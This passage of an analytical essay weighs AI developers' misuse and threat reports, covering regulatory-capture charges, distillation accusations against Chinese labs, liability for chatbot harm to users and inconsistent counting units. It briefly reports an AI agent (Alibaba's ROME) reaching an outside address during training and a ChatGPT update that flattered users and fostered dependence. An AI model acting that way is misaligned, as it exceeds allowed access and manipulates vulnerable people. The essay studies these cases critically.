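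Forrester nonetheless thinks security teams should read the reports. Only the developers can see what attackers type into their models, so without the reports this evidence would stay hidden. Security companies tend to reveal attacks on their own products only when forced to, which makes them look worse than the AI developers. Forrester also thinks it is unfair to hold AI developers to the reporting standards of specialist security firms.

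Forrester's point about unique evidence is mostly right, but an episode from October 2025 shows where it needs qualifying. The security firm Volexity reported that a group it called UTA0388 was using language models. It inferred this from the group's nonsensical decisions, its pace and the variety of its campaigns, but acknowledged that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. The same month, Nimmo and colleagues reported that OpenAI had banned ChatGPT accounts whose activity overlapped with that group's. At least one account had been opened with an email address that reportedly also sent phishing messages. Readers could match Volexity's evidence from the attacks with OpenAI's evidence from the prompts, which made both reports more credible. Such matching depends on traces like the email address, and Anthropic left such traces out the following month.

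I find the argument for lower standards less persuasive because a developer can copy an address from its logs without a specialist's skills, and Volexity and OpenAI had both published more checkable detail.

Forrester advises security managers to show these disclosures to their boards when asking for bigger budgets, so its readers also have a stake in alarming news.

### The charge of regulatory capture

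Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the interests of the companies it governs. For example, a large AI developer might seek rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals cannot.

According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, Democratic Senator Chris Murphy responded to the GTG-1002 report by calling for tougher regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him. LeCun accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten the public until governments regulated open-source models out of existence. Meta released open models of its own, so LeCun was not neutral either.

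Press coverage set this beside a similar charge by David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks made the charge on 14 October, a month before the report on GTG-1002 came out, so he was not talking about that case. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported that he was replying to a post by Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also rejected the claims, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*.

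The GTG-1002 report gives LeCun's theory little support. In it, Anthropic did not ask for legislation or discuss open models. It advised security teams to try AI for defence, and called for more sharing of threat information and stronger safeguards across AI platforms. The attackers had misused a closed model, which runs only under its developer's supervision. A case involving an open model would have been more useful to a company that wanted to turn lawmakers against open models. A supporter of LeCun could reply that Anthropic filed the shorter post under "Policy", and that open models cannot easily have platform safeguards.

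Murphy had supported regulation for at least five months before the report. Axios (2025) reported in June that he was already calling for it, and that he considered it a "fraud" for companies to claim that regulation would make America lose the race with China. Perrigo (2025), in *TIME100 AI 2025*, quoted him dismissing the industry's talk of ethical AI as "whitewash". The report may have given Murphy a vivid example, but he did not need persuading and was unlikely to be easily fooled by AI companies.

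Anthropic gained standing in Congress. Within two weeks, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) invited the company to testify, citing its "central role" in detecting and disrupting the campaign. At the December hearing, Anthropic's Logan Graham asked for "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing news of threats, Axios reported. This request fits the stated aim of collective defence, and granting it would not obviously burden a competitor.

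The hearing also touched on limits on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic favours. In the transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), Representative Shri Thanedar criticised President Trump for letting Nvidia sell such chips to China. But Thanedar's opening speech cited Justice Department warnings and two decades of foreign hacking, and did not mention GTG-1002.

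As for LeCun's prediction, open models remained legal and had official support in the United States in mid-2026. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration defended them while condemning covert copying by Chinese companies. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's motives in 2025, since a lobbying strategy can fail.

### OpenAI's policy language

OpenAI connected its threat reports to its lobbying more openly. Its announcement of the February 2025 report by Nimmo and colleagues cited the company's Economic Blueprint, a set of policy proposals, and OpenAI filed the announcement under "Global Affairs" as well as "Security". The June and October reports opened with links to OpenAI's submission to the White House on its AI Action Plan.

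In that submission, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked the federal government to override state laws on the security of advanced models and to protect companies that joined a voluntary federal scheme from liability. Lehane also asked for export controls to keep China out, freedom to train models on copyrighted material and limits on Chinese equipment in allied countries' data centres. A report about scams therefore linked to a request for less state regulation, which is nearly the opposite of what LeCun accused Anthropic of wanting.

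Both documents promote "democratic AI", but one principle in Lehane's submission is to prevent "government use" of AI tools to amass power and control citizens, while in the threat reports OpenAI aims to prevent such use by "authoritarian regimes". Only the wording in Lehane's submission covers abuse by an elected government.

The investigators did not stick to the narrower version. In June 2025 they exposed a marketing company in the Philippines, an American ally, that had used ChatGPT to mass-produce comments praising President Marcos. The case studies also do not argue for overriding state laws or loosening copyright. The simplest explanation is that the company's policy staff supplied the opening and its investigators wrote the rest.

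Later changes fit that explanation. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), omits the paragraph on policy and goes straight from the company's mission to its findings. OpenAI still used that language in its lobbying, as when Lehane (2026) wrote to congressional leaders in May about computing power, national security and AI built on democratic values.

Sometimes a case happens to serve the company's interests. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) reproduces an AI-edited picture of a data centre that a probably fake account had posted on X. OpenAI needs data centres and had written to Congress about computing power weeks before. But OpenAI could choose only whether to publish the picture, since the people behind the account had chosen its subject.

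### Why so many cases involve China

Four of the ten cases in OpenAI's June 2025 report probably originated in China. OpenAI was also urging the government to help American AI prevail over Chinese AI, so readers might see the number as part of that campaign.

There are at least three other explanations. China may account for a large share of serious misuse. Investigators may also have better leads on Chinese groups, because security firms have tracked many of them for years. Maschmeyer and his co-authors found that those firms' reports also concentrated on a few countries. Finally, the developers' access rules make Chinese users easier to notice. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so a customer there has to use a false location or a reseller. Anthropic looks for both, while a fraudster in a permitted country can open an ordinary account.

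A small difference in detection is enough to produce the number. Suppose a quarter of all serious cases come from China, and OpenAI is twice as likely to find and publish a Chinese case as any other. Then the Chinese share of published cases is:

(0.25 × 2) ÷ (0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1) = 40%

The same 40% would result if China accounted for 40% of cases and OpenAI treated all countries alike. With only ten cases, adding or removing one would change the share by several points.

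The way investigators describe cases is better evidence of a company's motives than the number of cases it reports, and OpenAI's record is mixed. In October 2025 it grouped several accounts under a heading about "authoritarian-linked abuses", with China as the example, though Nimmo and colleagues wrote that the uses appeared to be individual and not institutional. The heading suggests more state direction than they had found. They were careful elsewhere. They noted that they could not verify a user's claim to work for China's propaganda department, and they declined to attribute Korean-language accounts to North Korean hackers themselves, although the accounts matched other firms' descriptions of those hackers. This caution is evidence that OpenAI was not only looking for foreign threats to publicize.

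### Distillation as a policy matter

Policy and reporting are most closely linked in cases of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but American companies object when rivals distil their models covertly and against their terms of service. Lichtenberg (2026) placed their accusations within a long debate about the line between fraud and standard practice. In these cases the developer is both the victim and a competitor of the accused, so it has a more direct interest than when a stranger loses money to a scam.

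On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. The memo accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs (Taipei Times, 2026). Its title includes the words "American-Led, Democratic AI", according to Mahmood's written testimony to the committee. Eleven days after the memo, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

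Anthropic used the accusation to argue for export controls on chips. It wrote that much of the rapid progress of Chinese labs depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that extracting them at scale requires advanced chips. It concluded that the attacks "reinforce the rationale for export controls", although people take the labs' progress as a sign that the controls have failed.

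The claim about progress went further than the published evidence. A count of exchanges doesn't show how much a lab gained from them. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 150,000 exchanges, under 1% of the total. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any particular lab. Anthropic offered more evidence in September 2026, when it accused seven Chinese labs. It attributed over 151 million exchanges in three months to Alibaba and named three Qwen models that Alibaba had trained with them. It also cited its own experiments, in which distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than the labs had collected. Outsiders still have no measure of how good the Qwen models would have been without Claude.

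The claim about chips has a different weakness. Anthropic describes distillation as a way to acquire capabilities with a fraction of the computing power, so a chip shortage should hold back a lab less if it distils than if it develops everything itself. Anthropic could answer, correctly, that a lab still needs chips to train on what it has extracted. The attacks would then support the case for the controls, but also suggest how far labs can get around them.

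Unlike the GTG-1002 report, these accusations had a visible effect on policy. In April 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The next day the White House issued a memo promising to share information with American developers and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major American response to the developers' complaints. The memo refers to information held by the government, but the Just Security article notes that the public debate had so far rested on disclosures by the targeted labs.

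LeCun's charge fits this campaign better than the one that prompted it. Anthropic warned in February that the danger multiplies if labs release distilled models openly, and several of the accused labs compete with American companies by doing that. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the affair as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation", driven by unease about China's open-source models. Sanctions would also cause problems for American businesses that have built products on those models.

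Still, the accused labs might all be Chinese simply because distillation is harder to detect when it comes from a country where Anthropic sells access. A lab there could distil Claude through an account in its own name. This would break the terms of service, but the lab wouldn't need false identities or resellers, which are among the main signs Anthropic's investigators look for.

The reports also contain information that matters whatever Anthropic's motives were. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had silently passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, including confidential documents and working passwords, and those customers had a strong interest in knowing this.

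### Evidence against simple hype

OpenAI's threat reports include findings that a developer would leave out if its only aim were to make its models look powerful. In the October 2025 report, Nimmo and colleagues found no evidence that attackers were using new tactics or that OpenAI's models had given them novel offensive capabilities. Attackers were mostly using AI to do familiar things faster. The June 2025 report also describes an influence operation that had set up two Facebook pages with no followers, and it notes that most of the comments investigators traced to the Philippine campaign got no response.

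Modest findings are good evidence against hype but weaker evidence against self-interest, because they can serve a company too. OpenAI was asking for relief from state laws on the security of advanced models, and would benefit if readers concluded that its models add little danger. Its October 2025 report also estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than to commit them. This estimate suits OpenAI and probably errs in its favour, since scammers hide what they are doing and people checking a suspicious message don't. For example, if OpenAI counted 300 requests to check for a scam and 100 to commit one, but missed another 100 requests to commit one, the true ratio would be 1.5 rather than three.

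Anthropic, which has backed stricter controls, published an alarming case, and OpenAI, which wanted fewer state laws, published reassuring ones. I wouldn't infer much from this match between the companies' reports and their policy positions, because the cases also differed. In Anthropic's case, GTG-1002 used an agent that could run commands on other machines, while the people OpenAI caught were mostly asking a chatbot for pieces of code to use elsewhere.

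### Telling publicity from public service

Better evidence would come from the people the reports are meant to help. A company that mainly wants to warn others will get technical details to defenders quickly, whether or not it publishes them. A national cybersecurity agency, or one of the 30 organisations that GTG-1002 targeted, could say when Anthropic contacted it and whether the information helped it find anything.

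A developer would also reveal something about its motives if it gave equal prominence to cases that embarrass it, such as an attack outsiders discovered first or serious misuse of its newest product. In September 2026 Anthropic reported almost no misuse of its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. It added that the Chinese lab Zhipu had given up on extracting hacking skills from Fable and had turned to an older Claude model and an American competitor's, whose safeguards it considered weaker. This may well be accurate, and Anthropic admitted in the same report that Moonshot had got around one of its controls. But a reader would learn more about the company's motives from how it reports the first serious misuse of Fable.

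Reports of cases that weaken a company's policy position would be similarly informative. For Anthropic, an example might be a lab making great progress through distillation with very few chips. For OpenAI, it might be a harm that came to light only because of a state law. The absence of such cases from a company's reports proves little, since there may be none to report.

The suspicion about Chinese cases is the easiest to test. A developer could publish the countries of origin of all the cases it investigated alongside those of the cases it wrote up. If China accounted for 40% of both, the choice of what to publish would not explain its prominence, though the choice of what to investigate still might. If China accounted for 15% of the investigations and 40% of the case studies, the developer would need to explain the difference. It might have a good reason, such as the Chinese cases being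 the most serious.

Finally, readers can track whether a developer's mistakes tend to exaggerate threats. Honest errors should make a threat look smaller about as often as they make it look bigger. In Anthropic's post on GTG-1002, the wrong request rate and the broadened 80–90% claim both made the attack sound more dramatic. If each error were equally likely to go either way, two errors would both exaggerate the threat a quarter of the time, so this is very weak evidence of bias. Ten out of ten would be much stronger evidence, because it would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times.

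## Liability and the harms that go unreported

A developer that reported on people its chatbot had hurt would be describing a fault in its own product, and those people's lawyers could use the report against it. One would therefore expect developers to publish more about misuse, which they can show themselves stopping, than about harm from their products, for which they may be sued. Wanting good publicity gives them another reason to do this.

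The record fits this hypothesis at first sight. Among the developers compared earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports, but only OpenAI has published data on distress among its users.

But the same gap could appear at a company that had no fear of lawsuits. Misuse leaves traces in an account, but injuries mostly happen offline, and the developer rarely learns whether the person was ill before or recovered afterwards. Security analysts also have established conventions for writing up cases, and a case study of a suicidal user could reveal the person's identity. The size of the gap is therefore weak evidence of motive. Better evidence comes from how plaintiffs use what developers publish, and from what developers have published despite the legal risk.

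### How a published figure helps a plaintiff

In an American lawsuit over a dangerous product, the injured person's lawyers usually try to show that the company knew of the danger or should have foreseen it, and that it could have prevented the injury. The company's own publications are useful evidence on each point, because the company can hardly dispute what it has published.

Two suits from June 2026 show how lawyers use such material. In *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), Kristie Carrier sued OpenAI over the suicide of her daughter Alice, a 24-year-old web developer in Montreal who had confided in ChatGPT for more than a year. In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), the Florida Attorney General accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of deceiving consumers and endangering the public.

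| What OpenAI published | What plaintiffs used it to argue |
|---|---|
| A 2023 technical report saying that GPT-4 might give advice on committing crimes | Florida: OpenAI had known of the danger for years |
| An April 2025 post saying that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" | Florida and Carrier: OpenAI admitted a fault in the design |
| An August 2025 post on how it reviews and escalates worrying conversations | Carrier: OpenAI had the means to intervene |
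| Its October 2025 estimates of users in distress | Neither cites them in its account of the facts |

OpenAI wrote the April 2025 post to explain why, after about a week, it was withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The Florida Attorney General applies the phrase to GPT-4o in general and names five people who used the model. One of them, 16-year-old Adam Raine, died before OpenAI released the update. OpenAI's statement about one update does not prove that GPT-4o flattered users before then, though it may well have. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude from this that if the company describes a small failure frankly, others will later treat the description as an admission of something much larger.

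American courts generally don't let a plaintiff prove negligence by pointing to a repair the company made after the injury, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. An estimate of how many users are at risk is a measurement, not a repair, so a developer can't count on the same protection for it.

### What silence can cost

Withholding a figure carries legal risks too. According to Carrier's lawyers, California requires a manufacturer to warn of dangers that were "known or knowable" with the science available when it distributed the product. In Dye's model, a manager with bad news can pass for one who has no news. Having no news is a weaker excuse under the California rule, since a developer that never measured a danger may still be liable if it could have. In practice, though, someone has to prove what the company could have known, which is much easier with the company's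 own measurements.

Consumer-protection law also covers statements that omit important facts. The Florida Attorney General contrasts OpenAI's assurances to parents with its alleged failure to warn of ChatGPT's dangers. Eight more states sued in October 2026, accusing the company of misleading consumers about safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A developer that advertises its safeguards but does not disclose its failures is more exposed to this kind of claim than one that makes no promises about safety.

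Suppose that a developer has an internal estimate of harm, and that publishing it would add $40 million to its expected legal costs. If it keeps the estimate private and nobody finds out, the added cost is $20 million, because people will sue over the injuries anyway. If it keeps the estimate private and a plaintiff obtains it, a jury may punish the concealment and the cost is $100 million. Let *q* be the chance that the estimate comes out. Keeping quiet then costs, in millions:

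100*q* + 20(1 − *q*) = 20 + 80*q*

Publishing is cheaper if this exceeds 40, which requires *q* to be above 25%. The amounts are invented, but they illustrate how a developer's choice may depend heavily on how likely it thinks exposure is.

Legal privilege and settlements lower *q*. Privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a plaintiff can still demand a log of flagged conversations. But if the lawyers commissioned an analysis of that log, the company may be able to keep the analysis private, and the plaintiff would have to repeat the work.

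Settlements stop evidence from reaching open court. The two sides in a lawsuit often exchange documents under an order that restricts who may see them, and many of those documents become public only if a lawyer uses them at trial. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that Meta settled with states in August 2026, agreeing to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The settlement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media, so the public heard no more testimony from that trial.

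### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) is the best test of the hypothesis. It gives percentages, which the following table also converts into numbers of people.

| What the user's messages indicate | Share of weekly users | People per 100 million weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
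| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some users belong in more than one row, so adding the rows doesn't give the total share of users. The share in at least one row could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.37%, depending on the overlap.

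To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and measured how often such conversations occurred in real use. It warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the estimates a lot. A detector that finds most of the real cases will also flag some people who are fine.

For example, suppose 1,000 of a million users are in danger and a detector finds 800 of them. If it also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others, it flags about 900 people, or 0.09% of users. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it flags about 1,800, or 0.18%. The estimate doubles even though the same number of users are in danger. OpenAI did not say in the post how many people its system wrongly flags or misses.

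The estimates also measure signs of distress rather than injuries. Someone with suicidal thoughts may have had them long before opening ChatGPT, and the conversation may have helped. OpenAI points out that such symptoms exist in every society.

The rate at which ChatGPT responded badly to these people would be a closer measure of product harm. OpenAI published the change in that rate but not the rate itself. It estimated that responses falling short of its standards were 65% rarer in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and about 80% rarer in those about emotional reliance, than with the version of GPT-5 it released on 15 August. A 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% of responses to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%.

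OpenAI did report absolute scores for its own tests, each of which used more than 1,000 difficult conversations. The August model met the company's standards in 27% of the mental-health conversations, 77% of those on suicide and 50% of those on emotional reliance. The new model scored 92%, 91% and 97%. OpenAI had chosen conversations that its models handled badly, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the error rates do not represent average use. Clinicians also found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

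The post is a partial counterexample to the hypothesis. OpenAI volunteered that a noticeable share of its users might be in danger, and that the model it had been offering since August failed most of its mental-health tests. But it disclosed this while announcing a fix, so it still appeared mainly as a defender.

The post came out two months after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI. The suit may have prompted it, but the timing alone doesn't prove that, and OpenAI said clinicians had been helping with the research for several months.

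Florida and Carrier both sued more than seven months after the estimates came out, so it is a little surprising that neither used them in its account of the facts. Timing may explain Carrier's omission, since Alice died in July 2025 and the estimates show only what OpenAI knew in October. Her mother's lawyers could still argue that OpenAI could have made the same measurement, and learned of the danger, sooner. The estimates would be stronger evidence for someone injured after they came out. The test scores could also help such a person, since they suggest that OpenAI could make a much safer model within about two months.

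OpenAI called the estimates initial and warned that they might change materially and that later measurements might not be comparable. It committed to including emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies in its standard tests of future models, but did not promise to publish another estimate of the share of users in distress.

When the eight states sued a year later, OpenAI gave the press a different kind of figure. According to Levy, the company said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. Both statements can be true while a small group is in trouble. If 95 teenagers use ChatGPT for five minutes a day and five use it for 200 minutes, the average is 14.75 minutes.

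### What the lawsuits revealed

A legal complaint gives the plaintiff's account before the company has answered it in court. It can still contain documents and details that the company has not published.

In *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation*, a suit filed in April 2026, a San Francisco woman alleges that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. According to emails she quotes, OpenAI deactivated his account on 28 August 2025 for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons", and rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it restored the account and apologised to him.

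In November she reported the man to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling". She says the company never contacted her again. In January 2026 police arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with assault with a deadly weapon and communicating bomb threats. A court later found him unfit to stand trial.

Doe's lawyers say that OpenAI had never publicly disclosed this category of flag. An enforcement count also would not show that the company had banned someone, upheld the ban and then reversed it within a day. Doe knew this only because the man had blind-copied her on his emails to OpenAI.

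Some of the inferences Doe's lawyers draw are weaker evidence than the emails. They argue that OpenAI would not have a flag for mass-casualty weapons unless such content were widespread, but a company might also build one for something very rare and very dangerous. They also write that the account contained conversations with titles such as "Violence list expansion" when OpenAI restored it, but the screenshot they rely on dates from four weeks later, and Doe has no access to the man's chat logs. The man may have had nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction, as OpenAI's reversal suggests, and still have been dangerous to her.

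Carrier's lawyers had chat logs and count about 41 occasions between January 2024 and July 2025 when Alice expressed suicidal thoughts. They allege that OpenAI's systems never blocked or ended a conversation. They say ChatGPT responded appropriately in 2024 and still gave her a crisis number the day before she died, but allege that it also fostered her dependence on it, criticised crisis lines when she did, and repeatedly invited her to keep talking.

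OpenAI's weekly estimates don't follow individuals over time, as a record of one person over 18 months does. If 0.15% of a stable group of users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the share who do so over a year could be anywhere from 0.15%, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if they are different people every week. Those would be very different problems, and a developer with account histories could tell which one it has.

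The state suits contain less new evidence. PBS's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* reports that Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings. But the 128 footnotes to the state's factual allegations mostly cite news articles, academic studies, other people's lawsuits and OpenAI's own pages. The eight suits from October share counsel and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so they are not eight independent investigations.

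Elon Musk's suit against Altman over OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business also produced sworn testimony about safety. *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* cites press reports of that testimony. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had lied to her about a model's safety review. Helen Toner, a former board member, testified that Altman had decided to launch GPT-4 Turbo without a review by the company's safety board. Altman described himself at the trial as honest and trustworthy.

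Investigators may obtain much more. In June 2026 a group of states demanded records on how OpenAI keeps users engaged, how it treats minors and older people, and how ChatGPT tends to tell people what they want to hear, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The private cases may also produce documents. A San Francisco court is coordinating a group of these cases, according to Tech Justice Law, which represents several plaintiffs.

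OpenAI's public replies deal mainly with its safeguards. PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that the company told the states behind the subpoena it would respond "constructively". It answered Florida by describing a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors, software that estimates a user's age, and tools for parents. It added that pointing to this work "will not bring a child back", according to Sky News' *Florida becomes first state to sue OpenAI* (2026). After the October suits, its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said OpenAI wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

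It is well documented that plaintiffs search developers' publications for admissions. Tech Justice Law did so again in the case of a man with bipolar disorder, arguing that OpenAI's own research had shown a risk of loneliness and isolation. There is much less evidence that developers publish less as a result. OpenAI released its estimates after Raine's parents had sued, the opposite of what we would expect if lawsuits deterred publication. The o3 system card contained less about detecting misuse than GPT-4's, but it came out four months before that suit. Deterrence is still possible, since nobody outside a company can see the estimates that its lawyers advised it not to publish.

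### Failures that developers published themselves

Developers sometimes disclose their own failures first. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and explained it within about a week. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but users could already see how ChatGPT was behaving, so silence would not have hidden much.

Alibaba's account of ROME, the agent that reached an outside address during training, is a better counterexample. The episode happened inside the company, so outsiders could hardly have learned of it if the researchers had not written about it. But they reported no injured users, so publishing it carried little risk of a lawsuit.

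A similar incident with victims would be harder to publish. *Carrier v. OpenAI Foundation* quotes a California law that bars developers from defending themselves by arguing that their AI caused the harm autonomously. A developer that described its agent as acting on its own would give plaintiffs a detailed account of the harm and gain no defence from it in that state.

Cases took much longer to come out when developers were not the first to disclose them. Doe's suit revealed the flag on her former boyfriend's account more than seven months after OpenAI restored the account. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge suspect eight months before the shooting, but the public learned of the ban only after the shooting.

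Both of those users broke OpenAI's rules, so their cases count as misuse, and the hypothesis needs correcting. Developers readily publish misuse they stopped, but misuse they failed to stop creates much the same legal risk as a faulty product. The Florida Attorney General treats the two alike, citing both mass shootings and suicides as evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous. If liability discourages disclosure, the unreported cases would include the worst misuse as well as product harm.

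### Risk factors in securities filings

A company that sells shares to the American public must tell investors about its most significant risks. Leaving one out can lead to fines or lawsuits, so securities law gives companies a reason to disclose things they would not put in a threat report.

However, the duty concerns risks to the company and its shares. Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion expects to pay $50 million over a death linked to its chatbot. That is 0.1% of its revenue, so the developer might conclude that investors don't need to know about the case. A hundred such cases would be hard to leave out, but the company could describe them as litigation risk without saying how the people were hurt.

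Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 American public companies. The share that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In 2024 the average was only 2.7 sentences about AI risk per company, and 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in their business description.

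The researchers then read 444 statements about AI risk from 50 companies, including the ten largest listed technology firms. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. Companies increasingly mentioned cyberattacks, fraud and the technical limits of AI, but many statements were generic or gave little detail on what the company was doing about the risk.

From a company's perspective, vague wording is a sensible response to the law. A sentence saying that customers might misuse AI protects the company against the complaint that it never mentioned the risk, and gives plaintiffs almost no information they can use. However, in 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing a data-security risk as hypothetical after it had allegedly found a flaw that exposed users' data. An AI developer might face the same claim if it wrote that its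 chatbot "could" harm vulnerable people when it had evidence that the chatbot already had.

Regulators can push companies to write more. Earlier studies reviewed by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that companies under-reported climate risks until regulators intervened, and that they wrote more about cybersecurity after new official guidance. Researchers still disagree about whether the additional text was more informative.

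OpenAI will have to make this choice if it goes public. eWeek reports that it filed draft papers for a share offering about a week before the states' subpoena in June 2026. The draft was confidential, as is allowed at that stage, so investors could not yet compare its description of the risks to users with OpenAI's October 2025 estimates.

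## Inconsistent categories and units of count

Even if AI developers published every case they knew of, readers could not add the figures together unless the companies counted cases the same way. Two figures are comparable when any given event would appear in both or in neither, add the same number to each, and fall under the same heading.

OpenAI's total of over 40 networks and Anthropic's total of 11.4 million banned accounts use different units, so they can't be compared directly. If Anthropic bans someone who wrote phishing emails from a single account, its total rises by one. The same person would probably add nothing to OpenAI's total, because Nimmo and colleagues count only networks that the company disrupted and reported. It is also unclear whether a network needs more than one account. One case study in OpenAI's February 2026 report concerns a single ChatGPT account, probably run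 from Russia, that was used to write articles about African politics for a network of Facebook pages. That network was on Meta's service, not OpenAI's.

### Units of count

Published figures on misuse come in at least six units:

- An account is one registration with a developer. One person can hold many accounts, and a team can share one.
- A network is a group of accounts that investigators believe belong together.
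- An operation is a campaign with a common purpose, whatever accounts and tools it uses.
- An actor is the person or organisation behind an operation, and may run several.
- An item of content is a single article, message, prompt or exchange (a prompt and its reply).
- A report is a notice that somebody sends to a company or an authority about suspected abuse.

The choice of unit can change a count enormously. The following cases all come from Anthropic's September 2026 report.

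| Case | Claude accounts | Operations | Items of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| French advertising agency running fake news sites | 1 | 1 | At least 8,913 articles |
| Single actor in Bangladesh producing fake news | 29 | 1 | At least 300 stories and 1,500 headlines |
| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | 3 | 3 | No total |
| Chinese studio running fake dating apps | No total | 1 | About 2.36 million messages in two weeks |
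| Alibaba's distillation of Claude | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools | 1 | Over 151 million exchanges in three months |

The Bangladeshi operation used 29 times as many Claude accounts as the French one, but the French one published about 30 times as many stories, so either could correctly be ranked as the larger. The French operation also involved about 70 websites and more than 250 fake commenters on X, so its size could be reported as 1, 70, 250 or 8,913, depending on the unit counted.

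Counts of accounts partly measure how often a developer bans people. The Bangladeshi actor rotated accounts to get around usage limits and detection. If a fraudster opens a new account after each ban, a developer that catches the fraudster ten times records ten bans, while a developer that never notices the fraudster's return records one. An account can also belong to a case without having been misused. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian team developing a swarm of attack drones, but the team used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

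Counting operations avoids these problems but requires deciding where one operation ends and another begins. Anthropic gives most of the actors in its report a number beginning with GTG, for "Generative Threat Group". It numbers nine influence cases this way, but one number covers three Iranian operations and another covers four operations connected with Russian state media. The nine cases therefore contain 14 operations (7 + 3 + 4).

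A count of actors can be lower than a count of operations. In September 2026 Anthropic linked a propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic to Politology, a Russian organisation that grew out of the Wagner Group. The next month OpenAI described a Russian campaign in Latin America that it thought might also be connected to Politology (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). If so, the two operations would count as one actor.

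Readers can rarely match actors across companies by name because Google uses labels such as APT42, Anthropic uses GTG numbers, and OpenAI invents nicknames for operations. Anthropic did note that its evidence on GTG-20006 fits public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a name other researchers use. Labels can also change within a company. Anthropic first called the hackers behind the 2025 espionage campaign GTG-1002. Its September 2026 report mentions a previously reported GTG-10002, which is apparently the same group with an extra digit in its label, so software that matched actors by label would count it as two groups.

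Content is hard to count consistently too. Antoniuk describes an Iranian operation in which seven fake journalists had nearly 100 articles "published or republished" in about a dozen outlets. An article that ran in three outlets might count as one or as three. Anthropic attributed over three million exchanges to the Chinese lab Zhipu during ten days in June, but only 770,609 of them passed through the tool Zhipu used to clean up Claude's reasoning, so either number could be reported as the size of the campaign.

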